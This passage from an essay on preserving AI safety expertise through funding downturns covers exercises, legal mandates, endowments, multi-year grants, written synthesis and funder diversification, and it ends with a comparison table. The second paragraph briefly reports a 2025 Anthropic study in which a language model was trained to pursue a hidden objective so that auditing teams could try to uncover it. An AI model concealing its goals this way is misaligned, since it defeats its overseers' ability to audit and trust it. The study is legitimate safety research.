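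The model of organisational forgetting gives a rough idea of how much practice is enough. Suppose a team that has worked at a steady pace drops to a fraction f of that pace for n months. The share of its know-how that remains is

share kept = f + (1 − f)·λⁿ

where λ is the monthly retention rate. The part that f maintains stays, and the rest decays. With λ at 0.96, a team that stops completely for two years keeps 38 percent. If it practises at a tenth of its old pace it keeps 44 percent, and at half the old pace 69 percent. An occasional exercise therefore adds very little in this model. The model treats all practice as equal, though, and a good exercise can concentrate on the rare, difficult steps that people forget first.

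Exercises also help people notice when their skills are declining. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams to investigate without telling them what it was. Three teams found it, and the fourth, which did not, had no access to the model's weights or training data. Because the organisers know the right answer, an exercise like this can show a team that it is overconfident, which it might never discover by only reading about evaluations. A group could repeat the exercise every year with a new model and compare the results. This would take some computing and a few weeks of several people's time.

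Exercises are easy to cut, as at the Fogbank pilot plant, because nobody outside notices when they stop. They can also expand beyond their purpose: the exercises Congress set up to keep nuclear weapon designers in practice may lead to work on new weapons. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production*, reports that NNSA asked for $499 million for a new "rapid and advanced capabilities" programme, up from $305 million for the offices it combines. Congress had ordered a programme of this kind in the same section of the law that amended the exercises, so the new programme probably includes some of them. The request is only 1.8 percent of the weapons budget, but the programme's mission includes speeding up the delivery of new weapons, and a separate $100 million budget line suggests that three new designs may be planned.

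### Legal mandates and permanent posts

A legal mandate mainly protects jobs and equipment from a change of government or a loss of interest. The New Deal bodies that Congress created by law lasted longer on average than the rest. The law on exercises instead protects an activity, which has to continue even if officials reorganise the offices that carry it out.

Britain's AI Security Institute has neither kind of protection. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes it as a directorate of the science department, so ministers can rename, merge or close it without an act of Parliament. In November 2024 the technology secretary said he planned to give it a legal basis and more independence, but it was still a directorate when the government settled its spending plans in June 2025.

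Those plans do give it some security. The science department, DSIT, budgeted £66 million for the institute in 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. A government can revise such figures, but few nonprofits can predict their income as far ahead as 2030. However, with inflation at 2 percent a year, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy about 16 percent less than the 2025/26 budget. If salaries for AI researchers rise faster than other prices, the institute will have to hire fewer people or less experienced ones.

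People can leave even when their posts are secure. The institute kept its budget, but Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist and one of its most experienced researchers, left to lead Resolution, an alignment nonprofit that offers pay well above the nonprofit norm. A mandate that names particular tasks can also preserve the wrong skills.

Canada spread its permanent posts across universities. Its national AI strategy, with a budget of C$568.8 million, has helped universities recruit or keep more than 120 research chairs since 2017, Hemmadi reports. Many of these professors have since taken up questions about AI safety, according to Sandusky. A professor with a permanent job can move into a neglected subject without finding a new employer, and can train students in it. But universities are slow to appoint people, and they can also damage a field, as Oxford did when it stopped the Future of Humanity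 Institute from hiring.

### Endowments and multi-year grants

Long grants protect people from a sudden loss of income. In July 2026 Resolution, founded the month before, announced that it had received Coefficient Giving's largest grant to date for technical AI safety. The grant is about four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it started as a nonprofit, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026).

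According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base grant, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. The base includes a small budget for grants to other researchers and for tools and services shared across the field. Coefficient confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation.

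The protection this gives depends on how fast Resolution spends. At $20 million a year, $108 million would last more than five years. At $40 million a year, it would last about two years and eight months, and the larger organisation would find the money harder to replace. Growth seems likely, because Resolution gets more of the rest of the funding if it hires successfully. It expects to need further money later and hopes to raise it from several sources, including the OpenAI Foundation and the donations that might follow Anthropic's listing. Both of these would shrink if AI shares fell.

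In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving says it encourages its grantees to consider larger computing budgets and higher salaries, though it doesn't think every organisation should expand. Most of the grants above $20 million that it has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. This expansion makes sense if the next few years matter most. Under the rule for saving, it would be a mistake if a lean period were likely and the field would still need the grantees' staff afterwards.

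An endowment lasts longer than a fixed-term grant but pays for much less each year. If Resolution invested its $108 million and spent 4 percent a year, the $4.3 million would pay for about 14 people at $300,000 each. Spent over four years, the same $108 million would pay for 90 people. An endowment of that size therefore suits the small core of people worth keeping whatever happens, and funders can pay for the rest with fixed-term grants.

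Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, who managed the MacArthur Foundation's nuclear programme, report that when the foundation left the field, one organisation proposed putting its final award into an endowment to fund a nuclear policy fellowship permanently. Another used a flexible multi-year award to persuade an individual donor to match it. The fellowship would keep bringing in newcomers but might do little for experts already in the field, who would still need salaries from elsewhere.

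Endowments fail when their investments lose value or when a host does not do what it agreed to, as at Cornell. They also prevent the donor from reconsidering, so an endowed fellowship will keep attracting able people to a subject after it has stopped mattering.

### Written synthesis

Good written explanations protect against the loss of records and reduce the time newcomers need from experts. Chris Olah and Shan Carter, two researchers then at Google, argued in a 2017 essay that most fields are bad at producing them. They used "research debt" to mean the extra work needed to understand a subject because earlier researchers left it in poor shape. Some papers explain their ideas badly. Others present an idea before anyone has found the clearest way to think about it, or use notation that makes it needlessly hard. There are also so many papers that a newcomer can't tell which to read.

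The essay compares learning a subject to climbing a mountain. Each new researcher has to climb past everything that earlier ones left on the path, although a few people could build a staircase by writing good explanations. If an author spends 100 extra hours on an explanation and it saves 200 readers five hours each, the field saves a net 900 hours. Authors rarely do this because they have to put in all the extra hours themselves, and hiring committees usually give them more credit for a new result.

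Olah and Carter helped start an online journal, Distill, to change this. It published machine learning articles with interactive diagrams, and it treated a clear explanation as a contribution in its own right. In July 2021 its editors announced that it would pause for a year, and perhaps indefinitely. It has not resumed regular publication. The editors were volunteers, and several were burning out. They also doubted that the work needed a journal, since authors could publish articles in the same style on their own websites. Olah's interpretability team at Anthropic has done so since the end of 2021.

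Distill stopped while interest in AI was rising, so volunteer work of this kind can fail even outside a lean period. People still use its articles, which remain online, but the skill of the editors who helped authors write them was not preserved in the same way. A funder could avoid the same outcome by paying editors and making one person responsible for keeping the archive usable.

The people who understand a subject best have little time to write up what they know during a surge, because they are busy with new results. They have more time in a lean period, but there are fewer readers, so the work may not save anyone time until a new cohort arrives. A laid-off researcher could be given six months' pay, at a cost of perhaps $150,000, to write down what a team tried, what failed and why it chose one plan over another. The record would leave out habits the team never noticed, which sometimes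 matter most, as the impurity in Fogbank shows.

### Related jobs with a route back

When a field cannot pay its experts, it can try to keep in touch with them, but this is usually badly organised. In 2005, for example, Salakhutdinov was working at a bank in Toronto when he met Hinton, his old professor, by chance in the street. Hinton took him to his office and showed him a faster way to train a neural network, one layer at a time. Salakhutdinov might have stayed at the bank if they had not met that day. Instead, he left for a doctorate and co-wrote some of the papers that made the method famous.

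How much skill someone keeps after leaving AI safety work depends on their new job. Under the model of forgetting, a job that uses half of the old skill preserves far more of it than an occasional workshop does. An alignment researcher who moves to testing ordinary software for security flaws, or to checking the reliability of a company's AI products, would probably lose much less skill than one who moves into general management.

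This costs the field little because another employer pays the salary. The field does have to pay for people's return, which often means a few months of retraining and a supervisor. The Daphne Jackson Trust, a British charity, has for decades arranged part-time fellowships that include retraining for scientists who have been away from research for at least two years. Most of its fellows left for family or health reasons, so they may have been keener to come back than people who lost their jobs and found better-paid ones.

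AI safety has a large advantage in lean periods because AI companies want similar skills. But a researcher who gets used to a company salary and has shares that vest over several years may not come back to a nonprofit. Confidentiality agreements can also prevent those who do return from using what they learned. Nonprofits can make a return more likely by agreeing terms before people leave, such as a part-time affiliation, continued access to internal documents and a promise of an interview in the next hiring round. Experts who are away cannot do the teaching they would otherwise have done, so this measure does not help train the next cohort.

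### Funders whose wealth does not move together

Having several funders protects an organisation if any one of them leaves. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its main supporters.

If one of these funders changed its president or strategy, as MacArthur did, FAR.AI would have others to turn to. But a crash in AI shares could hurt all three at the same time, because the main donors behind Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund were early investors in Anthropic, and Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, made his fortune at Google.

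Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose each funder has a 20 percent chance of leaving within a few years. If the three decisions are independent, the chance that all of them leave is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. Now suppose instead that there is a 15 percent chance of a crash that makes every one of them leave. To keep each funder's total risk at 20 percent, the chance of leaving without a crash must be about 5.9 percent. The chance of losing them all is then

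0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059³ = 15 percent

The second and third funders reduce the chance of losing all funding only from 20 percent to 15. Replacing one of them with a funder that the crash would not affect, but that still had a 20 percent chance of leaving for its own reasons, would lower the chance of losing all three to about 3 percent.

Governments and old foundations with varied investments are the obvious candidates. The Alignment Project, a research fund that the UK AI Security Institute started in 2025 with £15 million, combines public money from Britain and Canada with contributions from companies and philanthropists. CIFAR is one of the partners. Governments also withdraw funding, as the American preparedness grants show, but usually for reasons related more to elections than to share prices.

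Having several funders takes more staff time, because each wants its own application and reports, and may want a different kind of work. An organisation with five funders can end up with five narrow projects and nobody paid to think about its work as a whole. New funders also need advice, and AI safety has few experienced grantmakers to give it.

### Protecting work that should end

The main drawback of all these measures is that, by protecting funding, they also make it harder to stop paying for bad work. A funder that guarantees an established researcher's salary cannot offer that money to a newcomer with a better idea, and in a lean period it may have no other money. For example, a five-year guarantee made in 2024 to experts in sparse autoencoders would have looked doubtful a year later.

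An outside review does not solve the problem of telling an unpopular but promising field from a dead end. In 2004, neural networks looked like a dead end to most computer scientists, and a panel of leading ones would probably have rejected the neural network programme that Mel Silverman recommended to CIFAR. Silverman was a physician, and the consensus swayed him less than it might have swayed an expert. Yet a funder that always ignores the consensus will support many groups whose critics are right. People inside the field are also poor judges, because their jobs depend on the answer.

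One way to reduce the damage is to protect people and let them change what they work on. Members of CIFAR's programme, now called Learning in Machines & Brains, also study the effects of AI on society. Project funding tends to keep a project going, whereas a researcher with a secure salary is freer to admit that an idea has failed. Resolution has said it would count evidence that alignment is hard as a useful result, which gives its staff less reason to hide bad news. A funder could go further by asking each protected group to write down at the start which findings would make it stop, and making the group's next renewal depend on whether it had looked for them.

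Fixed-term funding also helps if the term is long enough. CIFAR's five-year term gave Hinton's group time to produce results while letting CIFAR stop funding it at a set date. When a group closes, giving staff several months' pay and hiring a writer to record what they know would preserve more expertise than keeping everyone on a little longer.

The table shows whether each measure helps against each of the four ways a field loses expertise. "Partly" means the measure helps only if it is designed for that purpose.

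| Measure | People leave | Nobody trains successors | Skills go unused | Records disappear | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group kept at work | Helps | Helps | Helps | Partly | Members scatter when big money arrives |
| Regular exercises | Little effect | Partly | Helps | Partly | Managers cut them first |
| Legal mandate or permanent posts | Partly | Partly | Partly | Helps | The post survives and the expert leaves |
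| Endowment | Helps a few | Partly | Partly | Partly | It pays for an outdated subject |
| Multi-year grant | Helps until it ends | Partly | Helps | Partly | The grantee grows and spends it early |
| Written synthesis | Little effect | Partly | Little effect | Helps | Volunteers burn out |
| Related jobs with a route back | Partly | Little effect | Partly | Little effect | People do not return |
| Funders with unrelated wealth | Helps | Partly | Partly | Partly | The funders share a hidden risk |
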